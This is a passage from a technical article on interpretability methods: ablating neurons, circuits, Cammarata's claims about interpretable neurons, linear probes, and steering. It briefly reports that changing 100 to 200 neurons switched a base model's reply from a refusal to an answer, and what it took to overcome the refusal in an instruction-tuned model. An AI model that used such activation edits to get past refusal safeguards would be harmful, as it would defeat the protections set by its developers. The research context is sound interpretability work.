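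So if every solution to a task needs at least m such neurons, at least m of the layer's d neurons must match exactly. For example, if a task needs 300 such neurons, at least 30% of the axes in a 1,000-neuron layer would match. Harder tasks need more of these neurons, so more of them must match. Yamins and Nayebi also prove that for minimal solutions to hard tasks, weak alignment at the last layer extends back through all the earlier layers.

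Real networks satisfy these assumptions only roughly. They usually have more neurons than the task needs, and no affine map relates two networks perfectly. Yamins and Nayebi give versions of the theorems that tolerate small errors, but Brown and colleagues' results show that the axes of ordinary image classifiers can be far from aligned.

Neither theory covers the residual stream, where values can be negative and no elementwise function creates creases. Adam alone doesn't explain why axes recur there, since two networks could each align features with their axes, but not the same features. De Varda and colleagues suggest a combination of causes. A residual-stream coordinate that gets most of its input from a few MLP neurons may respond to the same things they do, and there is a reason for MLP neurons to recur across models. They propose testing whether the coordinates that match most strongly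 are the ones that get most of their input from a few MLP neurons.

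## When ablating single neurons is valid

The rotation test compares measurements of the same activations on different axes, while ablation intervenes in the network. A neuron can correlate with a property even if the network never uses the neuron for that property, but a change in the output after ablating the neuron shows that it has a causal effect. Inferring what the neuron represents from that effect is much harder.

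### What to put in the neuron's place

Zero ablation sets the neuron to 0, mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, and resample ablation sets it to its value on another input. Suppose an output depends linearly on the neuron, with a weight of 1, and the neuron's values have mean μ and variance σ². The table gives the average squared change in that output from each ablation.

| Method | Average squared change | If μ = 100 and σ² = 1 |
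|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | σ² + μ² | 10,001 |
| Mean ablation | σ² | 1 |
| Resample ablation, random input | 2σ² | 2 |

For a neuron whose activation always stays near 100, zero ablation measures almost only the network's dependence on that constant, as it did for the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B. Resampling has twice the effect of mean ablation because both the original value and its replacement vary.

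Mean ablation can produce unnatural values too. A neuron that is 10 on a tenth of inputs and 0 on the rest has a mean of 1, a value it never takes. Resampling always uses a value the neuron does take, though perhaps not alongside the other neurons' current values. Resampling can also add information. Suppose a neuron responds to the city in a question. Replacing its value on a question about Dallas with its value on one about San Francisco adds evidence for the wrong city, whereas mean ablation only removes evidence for Dallas.

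### Ablating any direction

The same operation works for any direction in a layer. If x is the activation vector and v is a direction of length 1, ablation gives

x′ = x − (v · x)v + cv

The dot product v · x is the coordinate of x along v. The formula replaces that coordinate with the constant c and leaves the part of x orthogonal to v unchanged. For zero ablation, c is 0; for mean ablation, it is the average of v · x over the dataset; and for resample ablation, it is the value of v · x on another input. If v is (1, 0, …, 0), only neuron 1 changes, so neuron ablation is the case where v is one of the native axes.

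In the two-neuron diamond, every coordinate has a mean of zero, so zero and mean ablation are the same. The unit in the next layer that adds the two neurons has outputs of 2, 1, −2 and −1 for inputs a to d. Here is what happens to them when we ablate each neuron, or each coordinate of the rotated copy:

| Ablated coordinate | Share of the layer's variance removed | Outputs for a, b, c, d |
|---|---|---|
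| Neuron 1 | 80% | 0, 1, 0, −1 |
| Neuron 2 | 20% | 2, 0, −2, 0 |
| Rotated coordinate 1 | 50% | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Rotated coordinate 2 | 50% | 2, 1, −2, −1 |

Ablating the first coordinate removes 80% of the variance on the native axes and 50% on the rotated ones, so the result depends on the choice of axes. The variance removed is also a poor guide to the effect on the unit's output. Ablating the first rotated coordinate removes all of the output, because that coordinate lies along (1, 1)/√2, the only direction that affects the unit.

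Ablating a direction v is equivariant, meaning that if we rotate the activations and v together, the ablated activations rotate with them. Ablating coordinate 1 is not equivariant, because coordinate 1 is a different direction on each set of axes. This matters most in the residual stream. *SliceGPT* proves that a language model has rotated copies with exactly the same outputs, yet ablating residual-stream coordinate 1 in two of these copies can have quite different effects.

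Ablating single neurons is valid in an MLP layer with ReLU activations because the layer's symmetries only reorder its neurons or scale them by positive factors, and neither changes the result of the ablation. For example, if a neuron's values double and its outgoing weights halve, the value that replaces the neuron's own during ablation also doubles, so the effect on the output stays the same.

Ablating an MLP neuron also differs from removing a direction from the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes an MLP neuron as adding one fixed vector to the stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. Ablating the neuron removes only that contribution, while removing the vector's direction from the stream also deletes anything that attention blocks and other neurons added along it.

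### From an effect to a meaning

If ablating a neuron makes a model worse at predicting French text, then the neuron's activation helps the model predict that text, compared with the chosen replacement value. This causal claim about the coordinate holds whatever the neuron means, even if the axes are arbitrary. It is much weaker than the claim that the neuron is the unit that represents French.

Researchers first have to show that the neuron affects the output more than random directions do. Let g be the gradient of the output with respect to the layer's d activations. Moving the activations a short distance t along a unit vector v changes the output by about t(g · v), and for a random v the typical size of g · v is ‖g‖/√d. If the neuron axes were arbitrary, the entries of g would also have this typical size and a roughly normal distribution. About a third of the neurons would then have a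 larger effect than a typical random direction, and the most influential of 10,000 would have about four times its effect. Researchers usually study a neuron because it ranked highest on some measure, so they should rotate the layer's activations, rank the new coordinates in the same way, and compare the top neuron with the top coordinate.

The random directions should also have the same variance as the neuron, since removing more variance usually disturbs the network more. Sometimes no other direction matches, as in the diamond, where only neuron 1's own axis has a variance of 2 because the data vary most along it. In that case, researchers can move each activation vector in a random direction by the same distance that the ablation moved it.

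The effect also has to be specific. If ablating the neuron reduces the model's performance on German and computer code as much as on French, the neuron may supply something the model uses for all text. Finally, no other neurons should be able to perform the same function, because if several neurons carry the feature, ablating one may have no effect.

### How ablation misses effects and creates them

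Suppose two neurons, p and q, are both 1 when a text is in French and 0 otherwise. The next layer computes ReLU(p + q) − ReLU(p + q − 1), which is 1 if either neuron is active. Zeroing either neuron alone doesn't change the output, but zeroing both makes it 0. Someone who ablated only one neuron at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

The opposite happens if the next layer computes ReLU(p + q − 1), which is positive only when both neurons are active. Zeroing either one removes the whole output, so each appears to account for 100% of it. The effects of ablating neurons one at a time therefore need not add up to the effect of ablating them together.

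Later layers can also compensate for an ablation. Normalisation does this automatically. Suppose the residual stream is (3, 4) and the model divides it by its length, 5, before reading the second coordinate, which gives 0.8. If a neuron contributed 2 of the 4, ablating it leaves (3, 2). Dividing by the old length would give 0.4, but the new length is about 3.6, so the result is about 0.55. The learned parts of a model can compensate too. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) reported that when one attention layer of a language model was ablated, another layer's contribution changed to compensate.

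The same normalisation can make ablating a neuron change the reading of a coordinate the neuron never wrote to. If a neuron contributed the first coordinate's entire value of 3 and nothing to the second, removing it raises the reading of the second coordinate from 0.8 to 1.

Unnatural values are another source of false positives. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory study of Google's small language model Gemma-2-2B, includes an example. On a question with the answer "Austin", adding between 0.25 and 2 to neuron 3428 in layer 18 raised the score of "Austin" relative to "the" by about 0.1 to 0.15 logits (a logit is a token's score before the softmax). Ablating the neuron or changing its value by a large amount in either direction lowered the relative score sharply. Someone who tried only a large increase would have got the sign of the neuron's effect wrong. Trying a range of values,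 including ones the neuron normally takes, guards against this mistake.

### Selectivity and importance

Early work on ablation concerned image classifiers. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues compared how selective a unit was with how much the network needed it. They measured selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1. Selectivity turned out to be a poor predictor of how much accuracy fell after ablation, so researchers who study only the neatest units may be studying parts that hardly matter. Networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels also lost accuracy faster than networks that generalised, as the researchers ablated more and more units.

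However, overall accuracy can hide damage to a single class. With a thousand classes, removing a unit that is essential for only one of them would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison later that year in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They also found that selectivity hardly predicts the loss of overall accuracy, but that it does help predict the loss on individual classes.

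### Circuits made of neurons

Several neurons can contribute to the same function, so ablating groups often makes more sense. A circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for some behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026, first released in 2025), Arora, Wu and colleagues looked for circuits of MLP neurons that make a verb agree with its subject. They used sentences that followed four simple templates. For example, the model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars".

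They scored the model by the difference between the two verbs' logits. Let m(M) be the average difference in the intact model, m(C) the difference with every candidate neuron outside circuit C set to its mean, and m(∅) the difference with all the candidates set to their means. Then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness is the same ratio after ablating the circuit itself and keeping everything else. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Both measures are necessary because neurons can be redundant. In the example of two neurons, p and q, that each signal French, a circuit containing only p has a faithfulness of 1 under zero ablation. But its completeness is also 1, because q still signals French when p is ablated.

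There are too many sets of neurons to test them all, so Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons. A neuron's score is the difference between its values on a sentence and on a counterpart with the other grammatical number, multiplied by the gradient of the logit difference. They computed the gradient with RelP, which treats parts of each nonlinearity as constants. For example, SiLU multiplies its input by a factor that depends on the input, and RelP holds that factor fixed. This approximation affects only the ranking, because they tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

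Arora and colleagues found that a circuit of about 200 MLP neurons, counted separately at each position in the sentence, was enough for almost perfect faithfulness and completeness in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons. Circuits of SAE latents were no sparser. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they used the MLP block's output, which is in residual-stream coordinates, as the neuron baseline. With an older attribution method, circuits in those coordinates had to be about 100 times larger than circuits of MLP neurons, as one would expect if only the MLP neurons have a strongly privileged basis.

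The 200 neurons are jointly sufficient and necessary for agreement in these templates. This doesn't show that any one of them represents grammatical number, or that the same 200 would handle agreement in ordinary text, where sentences vary more.

Arora and colleagues came closer to claims about single neurons using 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, their method selected 257 neurons. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which a language model had written in earlier work, and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". Then they multiplied each group's activations by factors between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" could change the model's top answer, usually in a way that fitted the group's label. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named a state capital other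 than Austin.

Arora and colleagues changed the activation of a single neuron in layer 23, described as responding to "is" in statements about state capitals. For most of the 50 questions, this changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state ("Texas" instead of "Austin"). This is good evidence that the neuron has a specific role, because the change was consistent across questions and the model still gave a related answer instead of breaking down.

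### A few neurons in Gemma-2-2B

*Do we need sparsity afterall?* tested neurons that looked much less promising. Most of Gemma-2-2B's 239,616 MLP neurons were active on many tokens, with no obvious pattern. The project, which took one person about 20 hours, compared a question about Dallas with one about San Francisco and moved some neurons from their Dallas values towards their San Francisco values. Moving a neuron all the way to its San Francisco value is resample ablation with a chosen input.

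Neurons were selected by multiplying the difference between a neuron's two values, δᵢ, by the gradient gᵢ of the logit difference between the two answers. Changing one neuron in layer 19 raised the logit of "Sacramento" by 5.7 and its probability from almost zero to 15.4%. In one experiment, changing the top 100 neurons moved the logits by 11.06, compared with 0.05 for random neurons. When neurons were selected only from the later layers, as few as five could change the model's answer.

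The comparison with random neurons shows that the ranking works, but it can't show that neurons are better units than other directions. Most neurons' activations barely differ between the two questions, so changing randomly chosen ones does little. To first order, changing a whole layer alters the logit difference by Σ gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to neuron i's activation and δᵢ is the change in that activation. This sum is a dot product, so rotating the axes doesn't change it, but the share that comes from its five largest terms depends on the axes. Applying the same rotation to g and δ and recomputing that share would test whether the effect is unusually concentrated on the native axes.

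In the base model, changing 100 to 200 neurons could switch the first word of a reply from one that led to a refusal to one that led to an answer. In the instruction-tuned version, similar changes moved the logits by 5 to 7 but didn't overcome the refusal. Overcoming it required changing the residual stream in every layer and at every prompt position.

### Cammarata's audit

These experiments concern neurons that researchers chose for their effects. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay the AI company Goodfire published in October 2026, Cammarata argues that most neurons have a single, interpretable function and that researchers have misread the standard evidence for superposition.

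His main figures come from a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. The neurons in its MLP blocks can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". By his estimate, about 90% of poles serve a single main function, although many of these also respond weakly to a few closely related things. Around 7% combine two functions that are related to each other, and he has no explanation yet for 2% to 4%.

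Cammarata was once much more pessimistic. In 2023, he and colleagues at OpenAI could explain only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he went back to the same model with modern AI tools and now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that going from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like improvement. But the two GPT-2 XL figures concern the same model, and sampling error is only about four points either way, so better tools and different criteria must account for nearly all of the gap between them.

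The essay's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier. It responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and for years researchers cited it as proof that networks mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation. A 30 October revision, described in HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

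We can test what activates the neuron by checking whether it responds to new images as the V-shape theory predicts, but this doesn't show what the network does with the neuron. To show that this is the unit that carries information about V shapes, we would have to ablate it and find that the network became worse at distinctions that depend on V shapes, but not at others.

Cammarata also proposes that a neuron's meanings belong together because it learns to detect related things as it develops during training, which he calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He also trained versions of InceptionV1 that differed 300-fold in size. The smallest versions had broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. If networks mixed unrelated concepts when they ran out of neurons, these versions should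 have mixed them the most. In versions with a modernised architecture, he judged 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

### What counts as one meaning

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose. IBTimes UK reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and that he doesn't think the essay significantly changes the big picture of interpretability. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch.

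In a footnote to the essay, Cammarata partly concedes Nanda's point about definitions. He explains that the percentages depend on how weak an activation one counts and on what one regards as "one thing". For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which might count as one meaning or several. He describes the score as a rough indicator and doesn't think much depends on its exact value.

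A loose definition of "readable" also makes it more important to compare neurons with other directions. Random combinations of neurons can look meaningful too, and an AI tool that searches hard for a common theme may find one almost anywhere. A count of readable neurons is evidence for the native basis only if the same tools find clearly fewer readable directions after a rotation.

Cammarata and four colleagues used firmer criteria in a technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many small MLP blocks called experts. They sorted each neuron's activations by how the neuron interacts with other neurons, instead of by whether the texts look alike. Most neurons had a single function or one far more important than the rest, but they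 acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

They also used ablation to test their descriptions of neurons. Ablating a neuron raises the model's loss, its error in predicting text. They had a language model estimate the neuron's activations from the description alone, then replaced the real activations with these estimates. For strong activations, this reversed 73% of the reversible increase in loss. This test is much stricter than asking whether a description sounds right, because a description that fits the neuron's favourite texts but gets its activations wrong would reverse little of the increase. The descriptions also predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which is easier to tell apart than a near miss.

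All of these results depend on which texts were used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that the important cases for safety are unfamiliar ones, such as jailbreaks, nonsense, and patterns a model has to learn from the prompt. A description that works on ordinary text could fail on these cases.

### Readable neurons and sufficient neurons

Even if every neuron had a clear description, the descriptions might not explain what a model does. Hindustan Times reports Nanda's example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Similarly, the output of the unit that computes ReLU(p + q − 1) depends on a combination that is in neither neuron's description. Llama 3.1 8B has about 100 billion pairs of MLP neurons. Cammarata responds that understanding compounds,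 because each explained neuron constrains the explanations of the neurons connected to it.

The number of neurons a model needs for each token therefore matters. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 7.8% of expert neurons for each token and set the rest to zero, which raised the loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the increase in loss to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of dense models, though only 1.4-fold in one.

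inneratom-ai also found that the 7.8% looks better than it should. Tigges and colleagues left one expert that processes every token untouched, and including it raises the share they kept to about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together brings the share needed down to 12%. Larger models may well have neurons that are easier to read one at a time, as Cammarata believes, and still need more of them for every prediction.

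Including the connections between neurons makes a circuit harder to interpret. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections, in addition to the neurons themselves, to reproduce subject–verb agreement with more than 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a similar pattern in how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so ablating only one could easily make it seem uninvolved. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, which shows that knowledge can be spread over many individually readable neurons.

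Shone and Dunlap also show that a neuron can look polysemantic, judging by the inputs that activate it, and still have a consistent effect. A neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", as in John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

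A neuron can be useful for some purposes without fully explaining a behaviour. In their second article, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons based on which texts activate them and how they affect the output. Adding these neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

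## Linear probes and the choice of basis

A linear probe tests what someone outside the network can read from a whole layer, whereas ablation tests what the network does with a neuron. The probe is a weighted sum of the activations, Xw, plus a constant. Researchers fit the weights w to predict a labelled property of the inputs, such as whether a text is in French. A probe can use every neuron at once, but the penalty that researchers put on the weights determines whether the probe depends on the axes.

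### How the penalty sets a probe's invariance

A probe, like the next layer of a network, can compensate for any invertible change of coordinates M by using the weights M⁻¹w instead of w. Without a penalty on the weights, the best predictions are therefore the same in any coordinates. But researchers usually penalise large weights to keep the probe from fitting noise, and M⁻¹w may be penalised more than w.

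The table shows the weights that read neuron 1's value exactly from the two-neuron diamond, and their size by three common measures.

| Axes | Weights | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values | Nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | (0.71, −0.71) | 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Neuron 1 halved | (2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 1 |

A squared penalty (L2) is the squared length of w, which only rotations and reflections preserve for every w. An absolute-value penalty (L1) stays the same for every w only if M reorders the neurons or flips their signs. A limit on the number of neurons is also unaffected if M rescales each neuron separately. The L1 penalty and the neuron limit therefore depend on the native basis.

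If we minimise the total squared error plus twice the sum of squared weights, the probe predicts 80% of neuron 1's value on either the original or the rotated axes, but 50% of its original value when neuron 1 is halved. If we instead add four times the sum of absolute weights, the probe predicts 75% on the original axes and 65% on the rotated ones.

Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proved that logistic regression with a squared penalty is rotation-invariant. A rotation-invariant method ignores the axes, so it can't benefit when a property lies along one of them. Ng showed that if a single coordinate out of n determines the label, any such method needs, in the worst case, a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to n. With an absolute-value penalty, the number grows only with the logarithm of n. In simulations with 100 examples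 and one relevant coordinate among up to 1,000, the error with a squared penalty approached 50%, while the error with an absolute-value penalty stayed low.

Two practical details can change a probe's invariance. When neurons outnumber examples, many sets of weights may fit the labels perfectly, so fitting without a penalty doesn't determine a single probe. A common choice is the probe obtained as a squared penalty shrinks to zero, which is invariant only to rotation. Many researchers also standardise each coordinate before fitting, which makes even a probe with a squared penalty depend on the axes, because standardisation rescales each axis separately.

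### One neuron against the whole layer

A linear probe that uses all the neurons and a squared penalty is equally accurate however the axes are rotated, but the accuracy of a one-neuron probe depends on the axes. The gap in accuracy between the two probes therefore measures how concentrated a property is along the axes. In the diamond example, the best single coordinate explains 100% of the variance in neuron 1's original value before the rotation and 80% after it, while both coordinates together explain 100% in either case.

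Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, looked for grammatical attributes from 36 languages in the neurons of BERT and of fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. They found that most attributes were each reliably encoded by a few neurons in both, and that the attributes were more concentrated in fastText.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, applied this idea to the MLP neurons of seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested over 100 yes-or-no properties, including a text's language, a word's part of speech and a person's occupation. For each property and layer, they fitted probes that could use at most k neurons, with k between 1 and 256. One of their methods for choosing the neurons starts with a large set and repeatedly drops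 those with the smallest weights, refitting the probe each time. For small k, another method finds the provably best set.

Probes could detect some properties of the wider context from a single neuron, mostly in the middle layers. One neuron responded almost only to French text. Zeroing a French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average in the smallest model and by 0.2% in the largest. A probe for telling true statements from false ones needed about 1,024 neurons to reach 90% accuracy, and Gurnee and colleagues suspect that it picked up the model's response to unexpected endings rather than falsehood itself. On average, probes needed fewer neurons per property in larger models, but the number hardly changed for parts of speech.

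They also tested whether the axes mattered. For 21 compound words such as "social security", they compared the 50 best neurons in a layer with the 50 best coordinates after multiplying the activations by a random Gaussian matrix. The neurons were more predictive. Each column of a Gaussian matrix points in a uniformly random direction, as each column of a random rotation does, so for one-coordinate probes this test is nearly as good as one with a true rotation.

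A neuron can have several meanings even when the gap is small. Many of the neurons that almost perfectly identified a compound word also responded to a wide variety of unrelated phrases that were missing from the probe's examples. A large gap may occur because the axes are arbitrary, the layer uses superposition, or the property combines several simpler ones. For example, a probe for athletes may need several neurons because each responds to a different sport.

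Full probes can also all score close to the maximum. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) reports a median accuracy of at least 0.998 for full probes at every training checkpoint tested, so their accuracy couldn't be used to rank properties, layers or checkpoints. When all full probes are nearly perfect, differences in the gap between full-probe and one-neuron accuracy come almost entirely from the one-neuron probe.

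### Sparse probes in larger models

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used probes with an absolute-value penalty to look for MLP neurons that predict hallucinations (plausible but false statements) in six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each probe kept at most 0.035% of a model's neurons, yet detected false answers to trivia questions with 70% to 84% accuracy. Probes on the same number of randomly chosen neurons reached 56% to 68%.

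In Llama 3.1 8B, the selected share is about nine neurons. Predictions from them were 70% accurate on trivia but 43% accurate on questions about things that don't exist, where random neurons gave 51%. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, the selected neurons gave 97% on such questions. Gao and colleagues compared their neurons with random neurons, but not with a full probe or rotated axes. The results show that a few neurons can be enough for a useful prediction, but they don't measure how much of the layer's information those neurons hold.

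A penalty on absolute weights also doesn't select a unique set of neurons. Suppose two neurons are almost copies of each other, and the probe could use either one with a weight of 1. The sum of absolute weights is 1 whether one neuron gets all the weight or each gets half, so small variations in the data can determine which neuron the probe keeps. A squared penalty is lower when the weight is split evenly, because 0.5² + 0.5² is 0.5, compared with 1 for a single neuron.

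In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) found this problem when they repeated the search in two 4-billion-parameter models. In one model, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with a neuron outside the selection. When they ranked neurons by their weights under a squared penalty, at most a quarter of the selected neurons were near the top on any dataset.

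The probes still detected false answers, but the causal evidence was weaker. Suppressing nine selected neurons lowered accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while suppressing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop wasn't specific to the selected neurons. The drop was also unexpected, because suppressing neurons that cause false answers should make a model more accurate.

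Probes on residual-stream coordinates seem to have less concentrated weights. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) reports that in two Gemma 2 models, a residual-stream probe for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, had many tiny weights and no large ones. A probe on SAE latents relied on a handful of large weights but was less accurate.

### Similarity measures as agreement between probes

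CKA and CCA can also be interpreted in terms of probes. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) fit a linear readout from each of two layers to the same target z, which has one value per input. For each layer, with activations X, they choose the weights w that maximize the match between the output Xw and z, minus a penalty. They then compare the two outputs.

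If the penalty is on the squared weights, the best weights are proportional to Xᵀz, so the probe's output is proportional to XXᵀz. The dot product of the two layers' probe outputs is then proportional to zᵀXXᵀYYᵀz. Its average over random targets z whose values are uncorrelated and have equal variance is proportional to the trace of XXᵀYYᵀ, which equals ‖YᵀX‖², the numerator of linear CKA. Normalizing by each layer's score with itself gives CKA.

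If the penalty is instead on the squared size of the output, each readout is the part of z that the layer can reproduce. For layers of equal width, the normalised average agreement is then the mean squared canonical correlation. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a squared penalty on the weights, lies between the two. The measures have different invariances because stretching the axes changes the size of the weights needed to produce a given output, but not the size of the output itself.

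When z holds the centred labels of a yes-or-no property, Xᵀz is proportional to the difference between the two classes' mean activations. CKA therefore compares readouts along these mean differences, which do not account for the spread within each class, while CCA compares fully fitted readouts.

Harvey and colleagues also show that if the Procrustes distance between suitably normalised layers is small, their readouts must be similar on average. But layers with similar readouts can still be far apart in Procrustes distance. If each layer's table of dot products has a trace of 1, two layers at the greatest possible Procrustes distance have readouts with an average squared difference of 4/R, where R is the participation ratio of the difference between the tables. This average is 2 when R is at its minimum of 2, but only 0.04 when R is 100. This fits Cloos and colleagues' finding that a high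 CKA score doesn't guarantee a high Procrustes score.

These results are averages over arbitrary targets, but a researcher usually cares about a few particular properties. Two layers can agree on most random targets while only one supports a readout of the property the researcher cares about, so a probe for that property is the better test.

### Control tasks

A probe can also score well by learning something other than the intended property. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang check for this with a control task, which gives every distinct word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs. "Walk" might always be labelled "adjective", for example. A probe can learn this task only by memorising each word's label, so they define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In predicting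 parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task hardly resembles language, since the best model for it purely memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially when the probes were applied to a randomly initialised model. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe.

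A probe's control has to rule out the specific shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to tell successful hidden states from failed ones, but the success rate varies with a state's position, so a probe could just detect position. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis scored higher than this control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one.

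Untrained networks provide another baseline. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, probes on an untrained network had a median accuracy of 0.65 on the residual stream and 0.80 on hidden units, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

### Decodable but not necessarily used

Even a probe that passes these controls shows only that the information is available, and its weights can be a poor guide to where the information is. Suppose neuron 1 holds s + e and neuron 2 holds e, where s is the property and e is unrelated noise. The weights (1, −1) recover s perfectly, but the weight on neuron 2 only cancels the noise, since that neuron carries no information about s. The difference between the class means, however, lies entirely along neuron 1.

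The labels also affect what a probe detects. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a probe trained to distinguish politicians' names from random words may detect people in general rather than politicians specifically.

One causal test is steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the activations and measures how the output changes. If the activations X become XM, a displacement δ becomes δM, but a probe's weights w become M⁻¹w. A rotation changes both in the same way. But halving neuron 1 turns the displacement (1, 1) into (0.5, 1) and the weights (1, 1) into (2, 1). Anyone who steers along a probe's weights therefore assumes that the current scale of each direction is the right one.

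Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Let Δμ be the difference between the class means and Σ the covariance within the classes. They compared directions of the form

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

A small λ corrects strongly for noise within the classes, and a very large λ gives the difference between the class means. To make the comparison fair, the strength of each direction was adjusted so that all of them changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

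The best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. But the best truthfulness probe steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the mean difference. The best sentiment probe steered about as strongly as the mean difference, and directions between the two steered more strongly than either. This advantage shrank or disappeared when probing and steering used the same kind of text.

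Sadeghi and Becker also fitted linear maps between the models and used them to transfer each direction, with separate rules for weights and displacements. The transferred truthfulness and sentiment probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. The transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, a smaller share than the corresponding probe kept in 11 of 12 cases. Some of that loss may come from errors in the maps.

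*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) gives a starker example from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Steering along the direction of a probe with an AUROC of 1.000 reduced average tool use only to 1.235, while steering along the mean difference reduced it to 0.235. A probe trained on shuffled labels gave 1.755, so the real probe's direction had some effect. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) suggests a remedy. Restricting a probe to directions that strongly affect later layers made it steer much better and largely preserved its ability to detect the concept.

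Steering can show that a change along a direction affects the output, but not that the network normally relies on that direction. Erasing the information tests that reliance more directly, and the two tests can give different results. In a medical language model, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found that erasing information a probe could read lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points, an effect specific to the erased direction, but steering with a fixed vector didn't correct the model's errors.

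## Sparse dictionaries for features that do not lie along neurons

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a set of directions by reconstructing each activation vector from a few of them, so unlike a linear probe, it doesn't need a property chosen in advance or labelled examples. The directions don't have to align with the coordinate axes, so SAEs suit both the residual stream, whose axes are nearly arbitrary, and layers where features are in superposition.

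### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network with one hidden layer, usually many times wider than the layer under study. Its hidden units are the latents. If x is one row of the activation matrix, the SAE processes it in three steps:

1. The encoder gives every latent a score, s = (x − b)E + c.
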